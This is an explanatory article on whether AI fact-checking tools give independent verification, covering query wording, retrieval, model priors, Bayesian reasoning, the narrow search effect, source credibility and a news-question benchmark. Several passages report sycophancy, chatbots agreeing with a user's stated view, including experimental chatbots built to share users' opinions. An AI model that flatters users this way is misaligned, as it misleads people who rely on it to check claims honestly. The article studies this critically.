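# Checking claims with AI: independent verification or a repeat of what the model already believed

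## What an AI check does and what makes it independent

An AI check means asking a chatbot or an AI search tool whether a claim is true. A user types the claim into ChatGPT or Google's AI Mode, or tags a chatbot under a social media post, and gets a verdict of true, false or not enough information, usually with a short explanation and some links. On the social network X alone, *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

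The verdict is useful to the extent that it depends on whether the claim is true. It may also depend on how the user phrased the question, what the model absorbed during training, or pages that the claim's own promoters wrote. When those factors determine the verdict, it repeats an existing belief, which the user may mistake for confirmation.

### From the question to the verdict

Mike Caulfield created SIFT, a widely taught routine for checking online sources. In *Look before you leap*, he describes someone who searches for vitamin K and eczema, finds a page that praises the vitamin as a treatment and forwards it to a friend. The friend replies that the page is a blog post on a site that sells skin cream. The person could instead have asked an AI tool, "Vitamin K is good for eczema, isn't it?"

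That sentence gives the model both a claim and a hint of the answer the user expects. The model may also receive other information about the user. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use saved memories when it writes a search query, so if a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones.

The tool may answer without searching the web. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, says that Claude searches for information such as recent events, current prices and changeable facts about organisations. It answers other questions directly, including those about established facts and science fundamentals. A question about a vitamin and a skin disease could belong to either group. The user can make the tool search by explicitly asking it to.

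If the model runs a search, it typically rewrites the user's sentence as one or more queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after the first results, send a narrower query. Google's *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search* describes query fan-out, in which the model turns one question into several simultaneous queries. A question about a lawn full of weeds might become searches for herbicides, for removal without chemicals and for prevention. For the eczema claim, the model might search for the benefits of vitamin K cream or for clinical trials of it, and the two searches would return different pages.

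In retrieval, the tool finds pages and passes their text to the model. Google's AI features find pages using the same index and ranking systems as its ordinary search. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every result enters the model's context window, the text it can work on at one time. In later versions, Claude can write a small program to filter the results first. The model could miss a trial that found no benefit from vitamin K because no query targeted it, it ranked low, or the filter removed it, and the user would probably never notice.

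The model then compares the pages with the claim and writes its verdict, with citations. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a request for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model runs one query, uses one Wikipedia page and answers in one sentence, with a citation that can quote up to 150 characters of the page. Questions about a single fact typically take one to three searches, so a cited verdict may rest on very little reading.

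*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) is a small study that looked at what users do with that link. The researchers gave 20 people at a London university two tasks with Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, and asked them to think aloud. Citations made participants trust the answers more, and in most cases participants felt no need to open them. One who did, after asking about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, found that the link led to a training site about talking with people in distress, where "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. The participant at first held to the answer because it sounded logical, judging it by their own sense of what is plausible, and only then began to doubt it. The sample was small and mostly young women, so it can't establish how common this is. OpenAI warns on its help page that citations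 can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open them.

### Memory and retrieval

A model can return a verdict on a claim without retrieving anything because it has already learned one in training. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word in an enormous body of text and adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve the predictions. Later rounds of training, on example answers and human ratings, adjust the parameters further. The model becomes likely to produce statements that many texts repeat. The answer it would give about a claim before seeing any evidence is its prior. Researchers call the information stored in the parameters parametric knowledge. It doesn't include a record of the pages it came from, so a user who gets an answer from memory has no source to check.

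*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models can settle many claims from memory, and that when they are given outside text, their performance depends on how it is laid out. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) treats some searches as wasteful, because most automated checkers retrieve documents for every claim, including those the model could have judged correctly without them. It proposes estimating how far to trust the model's memory from how decisive its verdict is and how coherent its reasoning stays when challenged from the opposite side. Skipping needless searches saves money, but it has a drawback for users who want a second source. A tool that searches only when the model is unsure gathers the least outside evidence on the claims the model is most confident about, some of which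 it gets wrong.

Retrieval does not remove the prior either. The model processes the eczema pages with the same parameters that hold its earlier answer, so the verdict depends on both the prior and the evidence. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks pair each claim with clean evidence and are usually scored only on the final verdict. If the prior is right, a model that ignored the evidence gets the same mark as one that weighed it. The prior and the evidence may also share an origin. According to Google's guide, its search models learn patterns from publicly accessible web content. Retrieval draws on the same kind of material, so a widely copied error can reach the verdict through both.

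### How far a verdict should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change that a verdict warrants. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds in this formula express how sure the user was of the claim before the check, and are separate from the model's prior. The posterior odds express how sure the user should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the verdict is if the claim is true than if it is false.

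Suppose a user is 60% sure that vitamin K helps eczema, so the prior odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A checker that returns "true" for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones returns "true" for this claim. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the posterior odds are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, which is a probability of 13.5 ÷ 14.5, or about 93%.

Counting cases gives the same figure. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims are true and 400 are false. The checker returns "true" for 540 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones, so 540 of the 580 claims it marks "true" are true, or 93%. If the verdict on vitamin K had been "false", the likelihood ratio would have been one ninth, and the user's confidence in the claim should have dropped to about 14%.

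The 10% rate for false claims matters as much as the 90% rate for true ones. A checker that returns "true" for 90% of true claims but also for 60% of false ones has a ratio of only 1.5, and raises the same user's confidence from 60% to 69%. A checker that returns "true" regardless of the facts has a ratio of 1 and leaves the user at 60%, however confident it sounds.

Both rates have to apply to the particular claim and user. A tool may achieve 90 and 10 across a broad set of claims but do much worse when believers wrote most of the pages about a claim, or when the user has stated an opinion. Independent evidence is therefore a report whose errors do not depend on the user's opinion, the claim's own sources or other reports the user has already counted. Such a report can still be wrong, but its errors do not tend to coincide with those the user has already made or read.

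### Four kinds of dependence

A verdict can depend on the user's opinion because models show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with an opinion the user has expressed. The "isn't it?" at the end of the eczema question expresses such an opinion. In the extreme case, the checker returns "true" to everyone who leans towards the claim, whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the verdict gives the user no evidence about the claim.

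Dependence on the model's prior is harder to see. A tool can search, cite four pages and return the same verdict it would have returned without them. The model's memory may be quite reliable, but the pages have added nothing to it. The user makes a mistake by counting the memory and the pages as separate evidence, for instance by asking once without search and once with it, then treating the matching answers as independent confirmation.

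A check can also rely on the same sources that spread the claim. If a skin-cream company's page made the claim first and a dozen blogs paraphrased it, a search may well return the company's page and half the blogs. Google (2025) argues in *Top ways to ensure your content performs well in Google's AI experiences on Search* that AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, display a wider range of sources. A wider range helps only if the pages have separate origins. Google's guide for website owners urges them not to recycle what others have written, which suggests that recycling is common.

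A check can also depend on other checks. A user who doubts the answer may ask a second chatbot, but two models that learned from much the same text can have correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong about the same claims. Going back to a search engine has a similar weakness. Seymour and colleagues noticed that participants who wanted to verify Copilot's output often used the same search engines they believed Copilot had taken it from.

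Several of these problems can affect the same check. For example, a leading question shapes the search query, the query favours the seller's pages, and the model was trained on similar pages.

### When agreement adds evidence

In §265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considers someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks it by picturing a page of the timetable. This can confirm the time only if the person remembers the page correctly. If nothing can test that memory, Wittgenstein remarks, the person might as well buy several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it printed was true. He was arguing against the idea of a private language, whose speaker has only memory to rely on, but he applies a general standard, that justification "consists in appealing to something independent" (quoted in Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's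 Philosophical Investigations*). Asking a model whether it is sure is like picturing the timetable again, and opening five pages that paraphrase one press release is like buying five copies of the paper.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) worked out when another person's agreement adds support for a claim. He considers a novice who cannot assess the experts' arguments and is tempted to count how many experts hold each view. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that a listener hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, but their agreement adds no support for what the guru believes.

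The proof runs on the likelihood ratio. Let H be the hypothesis, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The ratio for their joint agreement is the product of two factors (the upright bar means "given that"):

- what X's belief is worth alone: P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)
- what Y's belief adds: P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

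If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree whether H is true or false, so Y's factor is 1 ÷ 1 and the product equals X's factor. Y's factor is also 1 if Y follows X 80% of the time both when H is true and when it is false. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

In the worked case, a second checker with the same 90% and 10% rates would multiply the odds by 9 again, raising the user's confidence from 93% to just over 99%, if its errors were unrelated to the first checker's. The user's confidence would stay at 93% if the second checker only reproduced the first one's answers.

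Goldman describes two ways Y's opinion can deserve weight. Y may form it without relying on X, as a second eyewitness or a scientist running a separate experiment does. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for objections X never considered, and agree only after those objections fail. For the eczema claim, a check would have to find clinical evidence from sources unconnected to the seller, or test the first answer's argument against objections it hadn't addressed.

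The philosopher John Pollock suggested a more relaxed rule to Goldman: without evidence to the contrary, a novice may presume that the experts are independent and simply count them. Goldman rejects this because people in the same field so often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third parties, and novices can know this. On his account, a small group of reliable, independent thinkers can outweigh a much larger one. Pollock's rule looks even weaker for chatbots that learned from the same public web.

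A model's prior can still be useful evidence the first time a user hears it. The model may remember the gist of dermatology textbooks that the person with eczema has never opened. If its answers from memory confirm 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, as in the worked case, and its errors are independent of the user's, then a confirmation justifies raising the user's confidence from 60% to 93%. A user who formed an opinion by reading the same textbooks should raise their confidence less, since any error in those books has already affected both the user and the model. If the same model then repeats its prior with links added, the user's confidence should not rise again, because they have already counted that evidence.

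### A starting point or a replacement for reading

Caulfield argues that AI tools give people a better starting point than a page of links. An ordinary search for vitamin K and eczema returns blogs, research papers, product sites and Reddit threads. Each is useful to somebody, but people go wrong when they mistake one kind of source for another. With an AI tool, the user can sort the sources before clicking, by asking for a table of opinions from medical associations and eczema experts, or by asking whether a particular journal is well respected.

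*SIFT for AI* describes the model's answers as "preliminary maps of the information landscape" and says users must eventually ground a claim outside the model. Caulfield's *projects* page summarizes the idea as "a portal, not a portrait". In one classroom exercise, on a study that supposedly shows chocolate improves memory, students trace the news story to the journal article and find that its highlights mention flavanols, not chocolate, before they ask the model for a table of evidence and rebuttals. Caulfield responds to the complaint that the model is doing the students' thinking by saying that beginners could not have come up with the right questions about such a study, but can investigate them once they have been raised.

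This approach assumes that the user asks follow-up questions. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate it?*, describes an example from Caulfield in which Google's AI Mode usually assessed a misleading photograph correctly but occasionally got it wrong. A follow-up request for the evidence on both sides produced an answer that began non-committally but firmly concluded that the photograph was fake. A user who stopped after the first answer could have been misled.

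Many people want to stop there and let the tool replace reading several sources. They have a reasonable case. A model can go through more pages in a minute than most people would open to research a skin cream, and Google presents retrieval as a way to produce more reliable answers from pages its systems have reviewed. One of Seymour and colleagues' participants said that visiting the cited site is extra work if the answer already contains the needed information.

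Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, argues that AI fact-checking concentrates the power to define what is credible in opaque systems that people often treat as neutral. Models trained on censored text may repeat a state's narrative as fact. Asmolov accepts that language models perform well on parts of verification, but wants them to present competing interpretations of a contested event rather than rule on it, without treating all claims as equally valid. This approach suits claims about wars and elections better than claims about an eczema cream, where the user mostly needs to know whether the cream works.

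In practice, the two positions differ in where independence has to come from. For Caulfield, much of it comes from what the user finds after leaving the chat. If the tool replaces that reading, independence depends entirely on the queries the tool sends, the pages it gets back, and how much those pages influence the answer compared with what the model had already learned.

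## How the user's search terms narrow the answer

The wording of a question can lead an AI check to return the user's own view. Someone who suspects that coffee is unhealthy might type "caffeine health risks". A search engine that ranks pages by relevance will return pages about risks, and a chatbot will list risks. The user's choice of words has excluded much of the evidence on the other side, even though they haven't told either tool what they believe.

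Leung and Urminsky (2025) named this the narrow search effect in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They tested it in 21 studies with 9,906 participants, and preregistered 14 of them. They expect the effect when people's beliefs shape their search terms, when the tool gives different results for terms that lean different ways, and when people are open to changing their minds.

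The effect is related to selective exposure, people's tendency to seek and read information that fits what they already think. Traditionally, people did this by choosing among sources, such as newspapers. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirming Our Biases?* that chatbot users may do it through the wording of their prompts, possibly without realizing it.

### What people type

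In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote the search terms they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged whether, and which way, each term leaned. The share of terms that leaned ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of coronavirus, and was 25% for caffeine. On all six topics, the direction of the terms correlated weakly with people's beliefs, at 0.13 to 0.24 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

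The correlation rose to 0.34 when another 713 participants each chose their own subject, a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Beliefs still accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the terms' slant. Just 8% of these participants said they had picked their terms to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out hardly changed the result, so most of the slant seems to be unintentional.

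Not every study finds this effect. *No Evidence for Selective Exposure in Search Query Formulations* (Bruns, 2025) reports a conference talk by Victoria Vziatysheva on a Swiss referendum about keeping the economy within the planet's limits. How people intended to vote did not affect their search queries, but the result they expected did. This may be compatible with Leung and Urminsky's findings, because they mostly asked what people thought was true or likely, such as whether gas prices would rise, while voting intention is closer to what people want. People's search terms may depend more on what they expect than on what they want.

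### What the tool returns

People who search for the benefits of caffeine may already believe in them, so it is hard to tell from their later beliefs what effect the search had. Leung and Urminsky therefore ran six studies in which they randomly assigned 1,658 participants to search Google for one of two opposing phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then rate the topic. On every topic, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned phrases. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy (a standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread).

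For caffeine, a third group searched for benefits and risks together. On a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning a more favourable view, people averaged 5.06 after searching for benefits, 4.43 after searching for both and 3.51 after searching for risks. To check whether the search phrase alone caused the difference, the researchers showed 251 other people the same balanced page of results and told them it came from one of the three searches. Beliefs did not differ according to which search people were told about, which suggests that the original difference came from the results themselves.

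The effect also appeared in a small real decision. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for benefits chose to take home a caffeinated energy drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

People also seem unable to tell when a result is one-sided. In another study, 674 participants typed their own query about a food or drink into a custom search engine, which secretly searched for either its health benefits or its health risks. Participants shown the benefits rated the item 4.30 on average and those shown the risks rated it 3.62, but both groups found the results about equally useful and relevant.

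In the ChatGPT experiment, the researchers showed 774 people an answer from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rather than having them chat with it. Each answer responded to one of two opposing queries on caffeine, gas prices, crime rates or nuclear energy. Participants' beliefs again followed the direction of the query, with gaps between the two groups of about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. The gap on nuclear energy had been almost three times as large after a Google search.

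ChatGPT's answers did mention the other side. The reply about caffeine's benefits, for example, added that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky describes the typical reply as about three detailed paragraphs on what the user asked, followed by a short caveat. Readers seem to go by the overall balance of the material, so the caveat doesn't offset the rest.

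Urminsky's explanation is that information on the web sits in separate pockets. The researchers sometimes found that the same website had separate pages on caffeine's benefits and its risks, and the query determined which one a searcher saw. A language model has a similar weakness because it predicts what text would follow the question, and text that follows a question about benefits is mostly about benefits.

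A user who asks for the benefits of caffeine should expect a list of benefits, whether or not caffeine is good for people overall. As evidence about the overall effect, the list therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It should hardly change the user's belief unless the benefits are surprisingly large or well supported, but participants changed their beliefs anyway.

### Whether newer tools correct the wording

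Current AI search tools rewrite what the user types, which could remove the slant. Leung and Urminsky saw this in an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing, which turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". According to Urminsky, the narrow search effect disappeared on the topics where Bing broadened the search this way. Bing did not do so consistently, and the effect returned for searches about caffeine.

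A chatbot that rewrites a user's query does not necessarily make it more balanced. PPC Land's *What ChatGPT actually searches for* describes Peec AI's analysis of 5 million searches that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Grok generated in April 2026. ChatGPT consistently altered users' queries, adding words such as "best", "reviews" and the current year. Those words might help a shopper, but they would not balance the query of someone who asked only about risks.

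The wording of a question can also affect the answer after the model has retrieved documents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested health questions with documents supplied to the model. Models agreed with the correct answer most often when the question's wording already pointed to it, less often when the wording was neutral, and least often when the wording presupposed the opposite. This order held across models and datasets, and misleading wording often outweighed helpful documents. *FramingQA* (2026) found that nine downloadable models changed their answers in law, medicine and finance when a question was rephrased without changing the facts. On political questions, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that wording in favour of one side moved models' stance 0.74 points from their baseline, while wording against that side moved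 it only 0.23 points the other way.

Models that run their own searches can have the same problem. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) set up artificial collections of pages that supported a right and a wrong answer equally, using different vocabulary for each, and gave models a hypothesis before they searched. A wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the loss varied a lot between models. For two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, the study attributes the problem to the retrieval stage. It can't distinguish a search biased towards the hypothesis from one that merely reuses its words, because the search tool ranked pages by those same words. When the hypothesis came from the user, sycophancy may also have contributed.

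### Searching again, reminders and broader results

Leung and Urminsky found no sign that a second search helped correct a narrow first one. They had 130 people look up caffeine with their own terms, and asked half of them to search again. Final beliefs correlated with initial beliefs at 0.58 after one search and 0.73 after two, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

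A reminder did somewhat better. In a study of 431 people, researchers assigned each person a search and first asked half of them how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite search term. The question reduced the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks from 1.67 points to 0.87. Leung and Urminsky describe this effect as limited because a clear gap remained, but nearly halving it is a substantial improvement. Outside an experiment, users would have to think of the opposite search themselves. *MetaCues* (2026) tested an AI search tool that gives users cues to engage critically, and found no significant change in the number of queries they made, the time they spent or the sources they clicked.

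The researchers then tried changing the tool instead of the user's behavior. In two studies, a custom search engine showed some participants the ordinary Google results for their own terms and others a broader set. In a third, 793 people asked a chatbot built on ChatGPT a question about age and mental abilities. One version had hidden instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other had hidden instructions to cover pros, cons and several perspectives. Answers from both were limited to about 250 words. The table shows average beliefs afterwards, where a higher number means a more positive view of caffeine or of how mental abilities change with age.

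| Tool and topic | Participants | Ordinary or narrow results | Broader results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, age and thinking | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| Search engine, caffeine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| Chatbot, age and mental abilities | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 |

In all three studies, participants found the broader results as useful and relevant as the narrow ones. The broader results in the caffeine study only alternated between results for the user's own term and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits", so a tool could broaden its results without ignoring the question. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button.

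These averages show that broader results changed what people believed, but not whether people became more accurate, because the researchers did not score beliefs against a correct answer. Urminsky also warns that broadening helps only if the added material is as good as the original results. A broader search on where Barack Obama was born could bring in conspiracy sites. For a question with two real sides, the user can get much of the benefit without a new tool. According to Urminsky, asking Google for "health effects" or for "benefits and risks" returns a mix of both sides.

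### Chat compared with web search

People may phrase their queries differently when they talk to a chatbot, and *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) provided early evidence that this makes the queries more one-sided. The researchers asked 115 people in the United States to research a controversial topic and write a short essay. The topics were universal health care, student debt relief and federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants used a conventional search engine, a chatbot, or the same chatbot with links to its sources.

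The researchers built all three systems themselves. Each searched the same 47 documents per topic, with 18 supporting the proposal, 20 opposing it and 9 neutral. The chatbots used a 2023 version of GPT-4 with instructions to stay neutral and answer from the retrieved text, so the experiment did not test a commercial product on the open web.

Coders marked each query as consistent with the person's prior attitude, inconsistent with it or neutral, without knowing which system the person had used. Bias was the share of consistent queries minus the share of inconsistent ones, so three consistent and two inconsistent queries out of five would give 20%. It averaged 1.5% for web search, 15.0% for the chatbot and 16.2% for the chatbot with links. Participants made only three or four queries each, so the difference between web search and either chatbot comes to roughly half a query per person.

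People select information through the articles they open as well as the queries they write. Web searchers opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that disagreed. Chatbot users did not have to make this choice because the chatbot summarized the articles for them. Its links made little difference, since users clicked fewer than one per session on average.

A second experiment, with 223 participants including the 75 chatbot users from the first, compared the neutral chatbots with versions that retrieved documents and wrote answers favoring either the user's view or the opposite one. Query bias was 42.9% with a chatbot that shared the user's view, compared with 15.6% with the neutral one and only slightly less, 12.3%, with one that opposed the user's view. Users noticed when the chatbot opposed them, but those whose chatbot shared their view did not rate it as significantly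 more biased than the neutral one. A chatbot that agrees with users may therefore lead them to ask more one-sided questions without realizing it.

Later comparisons used newer tools but measured other things. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had people learn about nutrition over eight days with either the real ChatGPT or Google without its AI summaries. Participants described starting with a narrow query in 33% of diary entries about ChatGPT and 4% of those about Google. A narrow query was a specific or personal one, such as how much protein to eat at a given height and weight, which may be sensible. The study is weak support for the earlier experiments because only 14 of 40 ChatGPT users and 21 of 40 Google users completed it, and Liao also worked on those experiments.

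Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, assigned 194 people either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a web search engine to research topics such as school uniforms and a ban on bottled water. They expected chatbot users to come away with fewer new arguments and weaker reasoning, but found no significant difference in either. This suggests that using a chatbot need not leave people with a poorer grasp of a debate. The result doesn't directly contradict Sharma and colleagues, because the study's main measures did not include the slant of people's queries.

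### Whether this is an echo chamber

In an echo chamber, people mostly hear their own views repeated. *The Chat-Chamber Effect* (Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos, 2025) uses the term for communication among like-minded people and distinguishes it from a filter bubble, in which an algorithm selects content to match a user's preferences. A narrow search requires neither a like-minded group nor any knowledge of the user. It is also easier to escape, because the user can reword the question and get different pages.

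Researchers now use the phrase loosely. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) applies it to people looking for live events, who explored an average of 1.10 segments of the catalogue by chat and 1.87 with ordinary filters. The chat searches were narrower, but they didn't involve anyone's beliefs. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), "answer bubble" refers to differences in which sources search systems show and how they summarize them, and the study did not measure ideological slant.

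Jacob and colleagues propose the term "chat-chamber" for a chatbot that gives users false information that fits their attitudes, which they then accept without checking. They asked 114 people in India and Ireland to use either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google to identify LGBTQIA+ elected representatives. On one question about Indian state legislators, ChatGPT gave the right answer to 3 of 25 people, while 24 of 25 Google users found it. Some of the 23 participants interviewed said a false answer had seemed plausible, for instance because acceptance of LGBTQIA+ people was growing.

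The study is better evidence that users misplaced their trust in ChatGPT than that it echoed their views. Of the 22 wrong answers to that question, 16 stated that India had never elected such a legislator, which does little to confirm the progressive views common among the interviewees. Other interviewees said ChatGPT had surprised them or given them a new perspective. The researchers did not measure polarization, and they tested an old model that answered from its training without searching the web.

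The experiments give good evidence that slanted wording produces slanted answers, and weaker evidence that people's beliefs slant their wording. They do not show that ordinary AI search polarizes opinion by moving people further apart. In Sharma and colleagues' first experiment, attitudes did not change significantly, and the essays were equally one-sided whichever system people had used. Chatbot users did favour an article that agreed with them over one that disagreed by about 1.8 points, compared with 0.8 for web searchers. The researchers count this as polarization, but they took those ratings only after the search. The clearest sign of a shift in attitude was among people who used the chatbot designed to agree with them, and that shift averaged 0.27 points on a six-point scale.

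Leung and Urminsky's data suggest that beliefs persist through a search without growing more extreme. They asked 751 people for their views on caffeine before and after a Google search. Some people used their own search terms, and others searched for benefits and risks together. The reported regression slopes imply that two people who began 2 points apart would end about 1.3 points apart after using their own terms and about 1.1 after the balanced search, though some of that convergence may be noise in the ratings. The slant of the search term explained only about 7% of the link between earlier and later beliefs, so most of the persistence had other causes.

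Researchers can measure polarization directly. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), US Democrats and Republicans discussed politics with a chatbot. The study measured their feelings about the other party, how far apart they thought the parties were, and their own positions. Polarization fell when the chatbot defied partisan expectations, either by playing a member of the participant's own party who disagreed with them or a member of the other party who agreed. The study tested political conversations, not searches, so a test of AI search would need similar measurements before and after people search in their own words.

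## Which sources AI search finds and whether they support the answer

An AI tool can assess only the pages its search returns. A Google spokesperson told The Conversation that AI Overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". When the query is a claim, the closest matches may well be pages that repeat it. In one example from the same article, an AI Overview linked to a prominent conspiracy theorist's book for sale on Amazon.

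Several of the tool's listed sources may also share one origin, like the blogs that paraphrased the skin-cream company, and a language model may have written some of them.

Publishers' rules also affect which sources AI search finds. The BBC tells AI companies not to collect its pages without permission and has threatened to sue some that do. A tool that complies can still find the facts the BBC reported, but only on other sites that covered them. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, argues that as more websites block AI crawlers, AI answers depend more on low-quality sites, many of them generated by AI.

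### How the sources compare with ordinary search results

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches on Google from the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, so people who ask whether something is true are especially likely to get one. The overviews cited a median of eight pages. On average, 29.8% of the domains an overview cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, although Google says overviews draw on top web results.

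The researchers compared sources using a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and crowd ratings of websites. For example, Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. Pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for first-page search results. Much of the difference comes from platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, which supplied 14.2% of the links in the overviews and 49.9% of those on the first page.

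The overviews' advantage disappears near the top of the page, where people probably look most. The first result averaged 0.777, compared with 0.740 for the overviews on the same searches, and the first five results scored nearly the same as the overviews. The scores apply to whole sites rather than individual pages, and they cover only about 60% of the cited pages.

*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found the opposite, that AI search shows significantly more low-credibility sources than traditional search. Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier work sorted sites into classes so broad that a careful newspaper and a partisan one could fall into the same class. But their result held when they used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, the database used for the earlier finding. The results may differ more because of the choice of searches or the date than because of the choice of score.

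Other tools draw on different sources. For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues sent 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with and without web search, to Google's AI Overviews and to ordinary Google search. They added Perplexity as a further check and listed the 100 domains each system cited most. AI Overviews and ordinary Google search shared 68% of the domains on their combined lists, while GPT-4o mini with search shared only 24% with AI Overviews and 25% with ordinary Google search.

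GPT-4o mini took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference sites and almost none from social media. AI Overviews took about 10% from reference sites and 8.5% from social media. Wikipedia was still the most-cited site in all three systems, so two tools can show quite different lists and rely on the same Wikipedia article. The queries date from around 2018 and are mostly about general knowledge, which Wikipedia covers well, so Wikipedia's share could be smaller for disputed claims or recent events.

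### Same-day news questions

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), a Stanford-led team, measured how often a search that goes wrong produces a wrong answer. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, they tested six chatbots for 14 days in February 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. From these articles, Google's Gemini 3 Flash generated 25 multiple-choice questions per service each day, for a total of 2,100 questions and, across the six chatbots, 12,600 answers.

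The questions asked for details such as a figure, a date or a place. One asked which city hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Each question had five options, and the wrong ones were plausible enough to be hard to rule out. All the chatbots had finished training before the events the questions covered, but could search the web.

Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead means little. In an earlier test of this kind, the best search-assisted systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024, but that test used different questions.

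Multiple choice makes the task easier. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions in both formats, and average accuracy fell from 86.9% with answer options to about 70% without them. The BBC is also prominent and well indexed, so stories from smaller outlets would probably be harder to find.

Search accounted for much of the success. When the researchers turned it off for the US and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. This was still above the 20% expected from guessing, because the models often had relevant knowledge of the people and places involved. But access to search does not guarantee a good answer. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a WIRED test in which some AI tools gave wildly inaccurate answers about the US capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

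The Stanford team used three language models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the search failed, finding nothing relevant or too little to go on. In another 32.7%, the chatbot answered from a page on the right topic but with different details. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the correct source. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, so these shares are approximate. The chatbot may be partly responsible for a failed search, because it writes the query and chooses among the results.

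The BBC's Hindi service, for example, reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language shipping site that gave the share as 10–12% and answered 10%, which matched its source. The researchers call such answers "smart wrong", but some may be correct, because the test accepted only answers that matched the BBC article. Someone checking a claim could mistake a true statement about a slightly different matter for the answer. In another case, a chatbot used a figure for crude oil imports to answer a question about total imports.

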